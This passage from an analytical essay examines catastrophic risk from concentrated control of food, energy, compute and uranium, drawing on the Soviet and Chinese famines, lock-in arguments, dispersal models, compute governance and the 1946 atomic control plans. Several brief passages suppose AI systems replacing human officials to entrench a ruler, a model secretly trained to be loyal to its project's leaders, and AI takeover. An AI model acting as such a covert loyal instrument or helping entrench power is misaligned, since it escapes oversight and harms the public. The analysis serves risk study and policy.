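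The governments in both famines controlled the police, railways and courts as well as grain, so they could stop a hungry family from buying food or leaving. A company that withholds compute has no such power over its customers, who can look for another supplier or go back to older methods. To cause millions of deaths, the holder of compute would have to use it against people, for example to help develop a biological weapon or run an automated army. No holder has yet done anything like this. The premise about capacity is therefore supported by past famines in the case of food, but only by forecasts in the case of compute.

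The cases do resemble central control of energy and compute in that one decision removes everyone's alternatives at once. Just as a hospital with its own generator can survive a grid operator's mistake, a village with its own granary can survive a planner's, but China's government had banned such granaries.

### Whose consent the rulers needed

About seven men, the Standing Committee of the Chinese Communist Party, made virtually all the decisions about grain procurement, but they relied on village leaders and officials across the country to carry them out. These leaders and officials delivered the grain even when that left their own villages with too little to eat. Survivors recalled that some leaders feared punishment and that others trusted the government to send food back if supplies ran out, because it had helped before.

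During the famines, rulers still relied on other people's consent, but they could get it easily because each official saw only one district and none had to agree to a plan to starve millions. An engineer who reassigns a block of chips may know even less about the purpose. AI systems that replaced human cooperation would go further by removing the ruler's need to frighten or mislead anyone, but no government has such systems yet.

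### Error, malice and escalation

China's famine began largely as an error, and concentrated control made the error harder to correct. A political purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who estimated harvests. Mao reduced the Standing Committee's meetings from twice a week to six times a year. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, warned the leadership about famine in July 1959, his colleagues did not reduce grain procurement, and many of them doubted that harvests had fallen. Local officials overstated harvests to win promotion or understated them to keep grain, so the small group at the top could not tell whether a report of hunger was honest or an excuse to deliver less grain.

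The famine in Ukraine was closer to malice. Stalin accused the peasants of sabotage and of waging a "silent war" against the state, and the state took other food as well as grain from villages that missed their quotas.

Escalation is easier to find in the history of oil than in the history of food. In the summer of 1941 the United States, which supplied about 80% of Japan's oil, cut off the trade to make Japan give up its conquests in Asia. Japan had enough oil in stock for less than two years of war. Its leaders concluded that they had to seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies before their fuel ran out, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor to keep the American fleet away. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, so the embargo did not start the war in Asia, but it probably helped to widen it, contrary to the American government's intentions.

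These cases show that holders of concentrated control sometimes do great harm, but they provide little evidence of how often. China's government kept much the same procurement system for two decades after the famine, but it took between 6% and 19% of the harvest instead of almost 30% and began importing grain, and the country had no further famine. A country can evidently live for a long time under near-total control of its food, provided the holder leaves a wide margin for its own mistakes.

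### The stationary bandit

A self-interested ruler also has a reason not to starve his subjects. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) compares rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so his victims stop producing anything worth stealing. A bandit who settles down and keeps rivals out does better by taking only part of each year's output in taxes and protecting the people who produce it. Olson got the idea from reading about Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s whose heavily taxed subjects apparently still preferred him to the roving gangs he defeated.

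The larger the ruler's share of his subjects' income, the more he will do for them. If he collects a third of all income, he gets back a third of any increase, so another dollar spent on roads or policing pays for itself when it raises national income by at least three dollars. On this reasoning, someone with a secure monopoly is less dangerous than someone about to lose it. Olson accepted that a ruler who cares only about the next year will go back to seizing whatever he can, like a roving bandit.

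Stalin and Mao were clearly stationary bandits, yet millions of their subjects starved. This may be partly because secure rulers do not always feel secure. In August 1932 Stalin wrote that the government "could lose Ukraine". Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) raises the more basic objection that Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power more than revenue. Olson later used Stalin as an example of his theory. According to Econlib's *Biography of Mancur Olson is now online*, he argued that Stalin took a huge share of the country's wealth by owning the land and capital and keeping wages low, while still rewarding extra work. That is a plausible account of Soviet factories, but it doesn't explain why a ruler would let his farm workers die.

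The loss to the state was also smaller than Olson's argument suggests. Markevich and colleagues found that grain production in the worst-hit areas had recovered by 1936, but the rural population still had not by 1939. In the meantime Moscow sent those areas extra tractors, and losing workers does less harm to a ruler who can replace them with machines.

The same reasoning gives a rough test of when a purely selfish ruler needs his subjects. Let y be what a person produces in a year, t the share the ruler takes, and c what the ruler spends to keep that person fed, healthy and orderly. The person is worth keeping to him if:

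t × y > c

If an average subject produces $9,000 and the ruler takes a third, he collects $3,000. Each subject costs him $1,000, so he has good reason to keep his people alive and working. If machines then do most jobs and an average person can produce only $2,000, he collects $667 and loses $333 per person.

Esteban, Morelli and Rohner (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *Strategic Mass Killings*, using a formal model of conflict. The model predicts that mass killing is most likely in divided countries where natural resources yield large incomes and labour produces little. Their data on countries and ethnic groups support the predicted role of oil, gas and diamonds. If income from AI works like income from oil, the prediction would apply to AI too.

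Losing a reason to keep people alive does not give a ruler a reason to kill them. If machines make him enormously rich, he could feed everyone with a tiny part of his income, so a little goodwill would be enough for him to do it. The people most at risk would be those who resist him or live on land he wants, because they would have nothing left to bargain with.

### Could others have stopped it?

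China's government had enough grain in reserve to end its famine at any time, but only a tiny group had the authority to release it. The government began to respond in the summer of 1960, after most of the deaths, and in 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves. The Soviet government closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus in January 1933, as deaths were peaking, so that starving peasants could not leave.

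Death rates were abruptly lower, by 25 to 36 per thousand, on the Russian side of the Ukrainian border. Markevich and colleagues take this as evidence that closing the border killed people. But the difference disappears once they account for where ethnic Ukrainians lived, so it is hard to say how much the closure added to the death rate.

The economist Amartya Sen is known for claiming that no substantial famine has ever occurred in a functioning democracy with a free press. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), he argued that people usually starve because they cannot obtain food, not because the country lacks it. If so, a government can prevent most famines quite cheaply if it wants to. In a democracy, the government learns from newspapers that people are hungry, and elections give it a reason to help them. Sen mainly compared China with India, which had terrible famines under British rule but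 has had none on that scale since independence in 1947.

Some critics of Sen's claim that democracies don't have famines cite the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67, though researchers still disagree about how many people died there. Sudan is a stronger counterexample. In 1988 a famine killed an estimated 250,000 people in the south while an elected government was fighting a civil war there. Sen's defenders can reply that southerners in a war zone had no effective vote, but this would mean that a democracy may protect only the people whose votes it needs. Democracies also tend to be richer, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of elections.

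Elections also do little about hunger that never becomes news. Sen himself wrote with Jean Drèze that India's ordinary death rate was far enough above China's to cause more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had. A free press and an opposition seem most useful against a sudden, visible disaster at home. They give much weaker protection to foreigners who depend on a supply the democracy controls.

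### Mass death and lock-in

Mass death requires a shorter period of control than lock-in. One or two years of bad decisions can starve millions, and the deaths are permanent even if the ruler later relents or loses power. Lock-in requires the holder to keep control for generations, though it may kill nobody and can begin without a disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a process in which people gradually hand over decisions, and the loss becomes permanent only when they no longer have a realistic way to take those decisions back.

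If a regime has a probability h of falling in any given year, its chance of lasting T years is (1 − h)ᵀ. At an annual risk of 1%, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. Raising the chance of lasting a thousand years to 37% would require cutting the annual risk to 0.1%. Lock-in therefore requires a ruler to remove almost every ordinary cause of collapse.

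The economist Bryan Caplan argued in "The Totalitarian Threat" (2008) that totalitarian regimes had softened or ended mainly because a leader died and the successors changed course, or because freer countries outcompeted them and gave the regimes' citizens something to compare their own lives with. Stalin's successors stopped the mass terror, and Mao's brought back markets. Better surveillance, longer lives for leaders and ways of screening people for loyalty would all reduce the internal threats to such a regime, and a world government would have no outside rivals.

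*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, extends the argument to AI that can do nearly everything people can. A ruler could store his goals digitally, with backup copies to correct errors, and staff his institutions with AI systems that don't age, tire or abandon those goals. They concluded that such institutions could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more. This assumes that developers can make AI systems reliably pursue a chosen goal, which they still cannot guarantee, and that no outside force overthrows the regime first. The argument is mainly about whether such lasting control is possible, rather than how likely it is.

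A dictatorship can control one country for a long time without any of this technology. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and it kept power through a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people. If one society's lasting loss of self-government counts as a catastrophe, North Korea already comes close. A regime that nobody could ever remove remains speculative.

### Harm without a decisive act

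*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) describes a path to catastrophe that, unlike the cases so far, doesn't require anyone to give an order. It starts from a world in which many governments and companies hold power and none dominates. AI causes several separate harms, such as cyber-attacks, disinformation, unemployment and a growing concentration of wealth and power. A polycrisis occurs when these harms interact and together do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

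Bales's main mechanism is that some harms reduce a society's ability to deal with others. Rising inequality leaves ambitious people with no way into the elite, and they may try to overthrow it. Repeated emergencies exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Rich people with private hospitals and guarded homes notice less of the damage and have less reason to repair it, although they hold much of the power to do so. Widespread disinformation makes it hard for people to agree on what the problem is.

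In this account, concentrated power is at first one harm among several and makes the others worse. It can later become the catastrophe itself, if people with better access to AI keep gaining power while weakened institutions fail to stop them. The limits on Ukraine's satellite service may be a small example of these harms interacting, if the fuel shortage helped prompt the limits.

The polycrisis account relies much less on the premise about misuse, because nobody has to intend or even notice the overall result. It depends almost entirely on the premise that others cannot respond, and this is where it is most open to doubt. Bales argues only that the scenario is plausible enough to investigate, and he deliberately leaves out ways AI could help, such as by finding flaws in software before attackers do. He also mentions that harms can offset each other, as when an alarming accident leads to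 better regulation. Covid overloaded hospitals, but it also led governments and companies to produce vaccines within a year. Whether crises weaken a society or push it to act seems to depend on how quickly they come, and the account gives no way to measure that.

### Putting a number on it

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and then last a thousand years or more. He admitted that this was a guess. He lowered the figure to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not decrease, and raised it to 25% if that number drops to one. Nearly all the risk in his estimate therefore comes from the world's countries uniting. The estimate also leaves out mass death and any dictatorship over less than the whole world, so it does not measure the risk from concentrated control in general.

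Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, explain why better estimates are hard to get. An insurer can estimate the chance that a drug will cause liver damage because doctors know what liver damage looks like and have seen many cases. With advanced AI, some possible disasters have never happened and others are ones nobody has thought of, so an analyst cannot list all the events that need probabilities. People also tend to assume that the worst thing they have seen is the worst that can happen. Someone who judged concentrated control only by its history would worry about governments that collect grain but overlook the risk from control of data centres.

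They propose that one group should write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters should estimate how likely and how costly each one is. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, insurers were asked to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. A scenario about compute might describe how a chief executive redirects a fleet of chips to an attack, and the underwriters would then have to consider how many employees must go along with it.

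An underwriter's probability for something that has never happened is still a judgement, but critics can see which steps it depends on. Detail can also mislead, because people tend to find a vivid, specific story more believable than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely to come true.

### The weakest premise for each flow

History gives some support to all four premises in the case of food. The premise that the rulers needed nobody's consent has the least support, because a great many officials had to carry out their orders.

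A weak point in the argument that control over fuel leads to catastrophe is the assumption that others cannot respond in time. Substitution and stockpiles softened the effects of both the closure of the Strait of Hormuz and Germany's loss of Russian gas. The assumption is much stronger for a poor country at war that has no reserves and cannot afford to outbid richer buyers.

Electricity differs because victims can seldom switch to another grid, and a government that controls the territory can keep the power off indefinitely. The premise about capacity is doubtful because nobody has shown that a power cut would kill millions if food, fuel and medicine still got through, although in Tigray the government restricted all of them together.

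Capacity is also the weakest premise for satellite connections and rare earths. Losing either is unlikely to lead to millions of deaths unless the dispute grows into a larger war, as the dispute over Japan's oil did.

Withholding compute also lacks the capacity to cause a catastrophe. If the holder uses the compute himself, the premise that others could not stop him in time is fairly strong, because he can redirect the chips quickly and outsiders would find it hard to notice. The weakest premise is that he needs nobody else's consent, because most ways of killing or subduing millions of people still require soldiers, laboratory workers or officials. How long that remains true depends on how soon robots and AI agents can do those jobs.

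## Whether dispersing control makes misuse more or less likely

A company that controls a fleet of chips alone might misuse it because it needs nobody else's consent. Dividing the chips among ten companies would reduce the harm each could do, but it would also mean ten chief executives who might do something terrible with their share and ten networks that an intruder could break into.

### A model of dispersal

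A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what the answer depends on. Suppose N holders have equal shares of a flow, and each misuses its share with probability p. Misusing the whole flow does 1 unit of harm, and misusing a share x does x^a units. Then:

expected harm = N × p × (1/N)^a = p × N^(1 − a)

The exponent a describes how quickly harm grows with the size of the share. If a is 2, a holder with twice the share can do four times the harm. If a is 0.5, doubling the share adds only about 41%, because even a small share can do a lot of damage. With p at 5%:

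| | One holder | Ten holders, a = 2 | Ten holders, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one misuse | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Harm from each misuse | 1 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Expected harm | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.158 |

Dispersal cuts the expected harm by 90% in one case and more than triples it in the other.

Causing a catastrophe may also require a minimum share of control. Suppose the minimum is 20%, and each holder with at least that much has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. With one holder, the risk is 5%. With five holders of 20% each, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 23%. Six equal holders would have less than 17% each, so none could cause one alone. Dividing control among a few holders can therefore be more dangerous than leaving it with one, even if dividing it slightly further would remove most of the danger. If the minimum share were 1%, the risk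 would keep rising up to a hundred holders, when misuse by at least one of them would be almost certain.

Holders can also collude. If ten holders have 10% each, any two can reach a 20% minimum together. In the worst case, all the holders willing to misuse their shares find each other. The chance that at least two of the ten are willing is 8.6%, higher than the 5% for a single holder. If a catastrophe requires three holders, the chance falls to 1.2%.

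Rivals may make each holder less likely to misuse its share, because they can expose misuse or retaliate. If the harm from misuse grows with the square root of a holder's share, this deterrence has to cut each holder's chance of misuse by more than two thirds before ten equal holders would be expected to cause less harm than one. Rivalry can also make misuse more likely, if holders cut corners to stay ahead or attack because they fear being attacked.

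The model treats the holders' decisions as independent. Ten companies that must all obey one government are much closer to a single holder.

### When a tiny share is enough

The argument for keeping control in few hands is strongest when even a small share of it is enough to cause a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not get rid of those materials, and some people would destroy cities out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. If one person in a million would do so, that would be about 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

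Bostrom hypothesises that technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless societies become far better at policing individuals and at settling disputes between states. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

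Stopping nearly every attempt at misuse would take extraordinary surveillance, which could make whoever controls it very dangerous. Bostrom describes a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around their neck. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of world output. He accepts that such a system could protect despots from rebellion. A world government would also be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology took hold in it, people might never be able to try an alternative.

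Bostrom describes a second danger that more surveillance wouldn't remove. If a few powerful states can each destroy the others by striking first, each might attack out of fear, even if none wants a war. During the Cold War, submarines that could survive an attack and fire back made a first strike much less attractive. Whether two rivals are safer than one monopolist can depend on technical details like this.

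A nuclear weapon turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, and only governments are believed to have had one. Bostrom's argument is a good reason to find out what share of a given flow is enough to be dangerous, but it does not justify concentrating control over flows that are dangerous only in large shares.

### Mistakes by well-meaning holders

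Dispersal can increase the risk even if nobody is malicious. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. All of them want the best for the group, but each may misjudge the action's value. If the action is in fact harmful and each member has a chance p of wrongly thinking it good, the chance that somebody goes ahead is:

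P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

In their example, the action's true value is −1, and the members' errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time, and with four people, the chance that at least one would is about 50%. Many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia in the nineteenth century, but it took only one, the landowner Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm.

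Bostrom and his colleagues recommend that people in this position share information or hold back unless the action looks clearly good. Under one set of assumptions, a person should act only if they estimate the benefit to be at least 0.54 when there are two people, and at least 1 when there are four.

The same problem arises when any member can block something. If everyone has to agree, the most pessimistic member decides, as when one permanent member of the United Nations Security Council vetoes a resolution. Dispersing control over a critical supply therefore protects customers from withholding if the companies are competing suppliers, but not if the supply has to pass through all of them. Suppose each company independently has a 5% chance of wrongly cutting off a customer. If the supply passes through ten companies in a chain, the customer has about a 40% chance of losing it. If two companies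 can each meet the customer's whole demand, the chance that both cut it off is 0.25%.

*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that people who act without general approval usually do more good than harm. Whether they do seems to depend largely on the action. An engineer acting alone can prompt an investigation by reporting a dangerous project to the press, and others can correct the report if it is wrong, but nobody can recall a pathogen or an invasive species such as rabbits after its release.

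### Watching many users through a few suppliers

Concentrated control of one stage of a supply chain can make it easier to monitor whoever controls another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full statement of this argument for AI. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical objects. Governments can easily detect large clusters of chips and measure their capacity, and can deny people access to them. A few companies also dominate the steps needed to make advanced chips. A government could therefore register new chips as they leave the factory, find out who is building the largest systems, and enforce rules on those builders.

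Concentrated chip manufacturing could make dispersed use of chips safer. A regulator that knew where the chips were could let hundreds of companies own some and intervene if one gathered too many. But a regulator able to observe and withhold compute would itself have concentrated control over it. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the risks of this approach, and recommend excluding small-scale computing from the controls.

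*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why such oversight may get harder. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but the finished model can run on a few. Rules on training need to cover only large clusters, while rules on using a dangerous model would have to reach almost everyone with a suitable server. Nobody could prove to a rival country that every copy of a model had been deleted. Barnett therefore wants governments to be able to stop anyone from training a dangerous model in the first place.

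Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed for training. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a model takes 100,000 chips to train today, training an equally able model in the same amount of time would take 100 chips of the same type after about six years at the slow rate, or after about 20 months at the fast one.

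A government could try to slow this research by limiting compute, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes further ways around a limit on training. A developer can let a model compute for longer on each problem, or use a large model to teach a small one. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its original training.

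Barnett recommends acting early because chips are difficult to take back once they have spread, and better algorithms almost impossible. He considers the political influence of AI companies reversible. That seems optimistic if those companies, or the governments that oversee them, can use AI to entrench themselves. Irreversibility is a reason for caution both about spreading chips and about whoever would control them otherwise.

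### Using the power supply

A proposal from May 2026 would use electricity in a similar way. A large data centre is hard to hide or move, and it usually needs permission to connect to the grid. Its operator would have to disclose who owns the site, who its main customers are, and whether it will train or run leading AI models before getting a connection. Independent auditors would check the answers, and the authorities could cut the power in an emergency.

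Parts of this already exist for other purposes. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's electricity company, has a tariff for cryptocurrency mining that lets it require miners to cut their demand to 5% of their recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year.

Electricity is a weaker point of control than chips because so many people can generate it. Abilene's gas turbines could keep part of the campus running without the grid, so rules on electricity would also have to cover private power stations and their fuel. Cutting power to a data center would stop everything else running there, which might include software for hospitals and banks. A server with eight AI chips uses only about 10 to 15 kilowatts, too little for a grid operator to notice.

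Officials could abuse these powers too. A government could use a list of a data centre's customers to find its critics, and an emergency switch to silence them. The proposal's supporters acknowledge this and call for time limits, logs and independent review.

### Central systems that break

Supporters of dispersal point out that a central system can fail all at once. The energy analysts Amory and Hunter Lovins made this argument in *Brittle Power* (1982), a book based on a study for the American government. *Reducing Vulnerability* (Lovins and Lovins, 1984) summarises their argument that the United States had itself made its energy supply dangerously fragile. Fuel and electricity travelled long distances through equipment that had to be synchronised, and there were few spare parts. The systems also depended on one another. For example, gas furnaces needed electricity, and most power stations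 needed diesel generators to run their safety equipment.

The Lovinses distinguished a reliable system, which rarely suffers the faults its designers expect, from a resilient one, which also copes with faults they didn't expect. After a faulty relay blacks out a city, engineers usually improve the relay but keep the design that let the fault spread. The Lovinses favored using energy more efficiently and getting it from many smaller, more varied sources close to its users.

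A central system also gives leverage to anyone who can shut it down. When striking power workers blacked out Delhi in 1983, the government gave in within five hours. A minister or a company could have the same leverage elsewhere.

This argument can understate the advantage of large grids, which let regions supply one another when a power station fails. A village that relies entirely on its own solar panels cannot draw power from its neighbours. Local systems that normally share power but can also run alone would keep most of the benefits of both.

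Dispersing equipment doesn't always disperse control of it. Millions of European households own solar panels, but the makers of their inverters may be able to switch many of the panels off remotely. The Lovinses proposed dispersal mainly to protect against accidents and sabotage. For it to also protect people from misuse by someone with legitimate control, local owners must be able to run their equipment without the company that made it.

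### Strengthening the defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies works only as long as nobody else can build it, and that preventing others from building it gets harder as costs fall. They argue that the restriction also makes those companies single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into protecting the likely targets. For example, a good email filter stops a fraudulent message whichever model wrote it.

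Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argues that people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. In the dispersal model, better defences raise the minimum share of a technology that someone needs to cause a catastrophe. If they raise it far enough, even a widely dispersed technology becomes safe.

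However, defences can take years to reach everyone, and an attacker can target whoever is still unprotected. Buterin himself later suggested a fallback that would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need weekly approval from three international bodies to keep running. The approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use it to punish a particular customer.

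Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people carry out cyber-attacks or develop biological weapons. He still objects to a few private companies deciding, in the name of safety, who can work on the most advanced systems. He wants a shared research programme with enough money to compete with those companies. In *Our principles*, OpenAI also prefers decentralised power to a handful of companies controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It proposes giving as many people as possible access to AI.

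A company that gives people access to its AI model keeps control over it. OpenAI, for example, can see what its subscribers ask, change how the model behaves, or close their accounts. People who download a model and run it on their own machines do control it, but nobody can take the model back if it proves dangerous.

### One AI project or several?

The choice is hardest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended developing AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) warns that a careless or poorly secured project of this kind could damage national security more than leaving development as it is.

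Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares a single project with several. A single project would have no Western rival to push it to neglect safety. But regulation could also restrain rival companies, and competition gives them some reason to expose one another's failures. China might respond to an American project by combining its own efforts, so it is unclear whether a single project would make the race between the two countries better or worse.

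A single project would have fewer systems to secure and more money to secure them. But it would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to guard than several smaller projects combined.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have the expertise to notice if its leaders had trained a model to be secretly loyal to them. The project would have less reason to sell its best systems to others, and it would be closer to the president. Congress could require it to share its models and accept outside checks, but competing companies would have a commercial reason to sell access whatever the government's policy. Forethought tentatively concludes that one project would probably be worse.

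A participant in an online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* objected that every extra project adds another chance of building a disastrous AI system. If destroying is easier than protecting, one such system could be enough. Extra projects also make theft more likely. Thieves with a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single project would have a 70% chance of getting at least one model from three projects, even if their chance at each were only 33%.

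A Forethought author replied that one responsible project could help everyone by finding a way to make AI reliably safe, or by producing clear evidence that the usual methods are dangerous. The objector doubted that companies would give such valuable research to their competitors. The Forethought author also expected that the government could secure two to five projects well, which would make theft much less likely to succeed than in the example.

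Some of this dispute comes down to two probabilities. Suppose the leaders of a lone project have a 10% chance of seizing power, and with several projects the leaders of all of them would have to join in. Suppose too that each project has a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe by losing control of its model, through theft or error. If all these events are independent:

| Projects | Seizure of power | Loss of a model | Either |
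|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.9% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 8.7% | 8.8% |
| 6 | almost 0 | 16.7% | 16.7% |

Two projects are the safest choice with these invented numbers. More generally, two are safer than one roughly when a lone project is more likely to seize power than to lose its model. The same Forethought author later reached a similar view by other reasoning. He had become more worried about racing, and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

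The table overstates the benefit of the second project if the projects' leaders can collude, as *AI centralization and the One Ring* warns a small group might. Two American projects would also answer to the same president. If he could command both, the second would add nearly three percentage points to the risk of losing a model and give no protection against him. A second project in an allied country would be a better check on the president, though its government might be harder to persuade to follow the same safety rules.

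Several projects may also turn into one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that AI progress speeds up so much after the first AGI that the project behind it effectively becomes a world government. In that case, starting with several projects would help only if the others could stay close behind the leader.

Forethought lists several findings that would weaken its conclusion:

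- The government can secure one project but not several.
- Regulation cannot stop Western companies from racing dangerously.
- China cannot keep up with a combined American effort.
- Somebody designs checks that a very powerful project could not later ignore.
- A takeover by AI, or the spread of extremely destructive weapons, is much more likely than a dictatorship.

The case for a single project is weaker if several projects could afford good security, or if defenders can keep up with attackers. It is also weaker if the officials who would run the project already face few checks on their power.

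### Uranium, electricity and compute

The world's uranium enrichment plants can do about 60 million separative work units a year, and making enough material for one bomb takes roughly 5,000. A country with 1% of that capacity could make enough for about 120 bombs a year. Spreading enrichment plants to many countries would therefore increase the number of countries that could misuse them, since even a small share of the world's capacity is enough to make bombs.

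Keeping enrichment in a few hands also carries less risk of withholding than concentrating control of most other flows. Reactor fuel is compact, and a reactor typically needs new fuel only every one or two years, so a buyer can store several years' supply. Buyers still have reason to worry about individual suppliers, since Russia alone has more than 40% of the world's enrichment capacity.

Dispersing control over electricity, by contrast, makes people safer, provided the equipment can't all be controlled remotely through one system. The owner of a small generator can do very little harm with it, while someone who controls a whole grid can black out a country. A grid can absorb the loss of one power station but not of most of them, so the harm someone can do grows faster than the share of generation they control.

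Dispersing control over compute can make misuse more or less likely, depending on the threat. Replacing a country's officials with AI would take an enormous number of model copies, so dividing compute among independent holders makes this harder. But breaking into a hospital's network might take only a few copies, so each additional holder of a capable model is another possible attacker. Both threats together favour monitoring the large clusters that train new models, while dividing the compute that runs them among several holders whom no single person can command.

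That division may not stay safe for long. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after four years a given set of chips can do work that would once have needed 81 times as many. Defenders get the same improvement, but a hospital may take longer to replace old software than an attacker takes to download a new model.

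## Arrangements for preventing dangerous concentration

Dividing a flow among several holders protects people only while the holders stay independent, and some flows are too dangerous or too costly to divide. Governments and researchers have proposed five main ways to keep holders independent or to make a single holder safer:

| Arrangement | Who owns the flow | Who decides how to use it | Whom the holder may refuse | Who can see its use |
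|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint international control | An international body owns or supervises the dangerous parts | Member countries, through that body | Anyone without a licence | The body's staff and members |
| Duty to serve | The same owner | The owner, within published rules | Only customers who break those rules | A regulator, mostly through prices and complaints |
| Antitrust | Several firms instead of one | Each firm separately | Anyone, though customers can try a rival | Courts and officials, during a case |
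| Several keys | The same owner | The owner and the other keyholders together | Anyone the keyholders turn down | Every keyholder, for uses that need approval |
| Oversight inside the holder | The same owner | Its leaders, within rules they cannot easily change | Anyone who breaks the rules, including the leaders | Auditors and selected outsiders |

### The atomic plans of 1946

In January 1946 the US State Department set up a committee to work out how the world could have atomic energy without an atomic arms race. Its leaders were Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public electricity agency. A group of consultants under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer wrote the plan. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, completed in March, argued that control was feasible because nobody could make a bomb without uranium. If bombs could also have been made from clay or iron,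 control would have been vastly harder.

The consultants did not think inspectors alone could stop a country from diverting its own plants to weapons. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would:

1. survey the world's uranium and thorium, and own or lease every useful deposit;
2. run all the mines, refineries and plants that could produce bomb material;
3. lease less dangerous material to countries for research reactors and, later, power stations;
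4. do its own research on atomic explosives, so that nobody else would discover a new route to a bomb first;
5. take over American plants, and finally American bombs, in stages.

Banning national uranium mines would also make inspection easier, because any uranium mine not run by the Authority would be a violation. If countries were allowed to mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would have to work out what the ore was for.

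Control of its plants and stockpiles would have made the Authority itself dangerous, so *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* recommended spreading them among many countries. The Authority's guards could not stop an army, but a country that seized the plants on its territory would alarm the others, which would have similar plants on theirs. The consultants estimated that the country would then need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. They also wanted to leave every safe activity to national governments and private firms, so that the Authority would have no more power than it needed.

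President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan* (1946) kept the Authority but added swift punishment for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. Baruch argued that a country might build a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, which left too little time for long debates. Five days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a very different treaty.

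| | Acheson–Lilienthal | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and refineries | The Authority runs them | Private firms can run them under the Authority's supervision | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | The Authority receives them at the end | The United States gives them up once controls work | The United States destroys them within three months |
| Punishment | Other countries respond to a clear warning | Swift penalties, without a veto | Each country punishes violators under its own law |

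The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none at the end of December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto them in the Security Council. OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, calls the plan a dead letter by early 1947.

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes that any one of several causes would have been enough to sink the Baruch Plan. One was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet uranium at the start, while the United States could keep making bombs until near the end. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union had only its secret progress and uranium supplies to bargain with, and that the United States was asking it to reveal both before deciding whether to continue.

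Inspection created a similar difficulty, because inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to bomb the Soviet Union. Neither government wanted a deal very much, either. American generals saw the bomb as a substitute for the large army they were sending home, and many officials thought the Soviet Union was years from building its own, though it tested one in August 1949.

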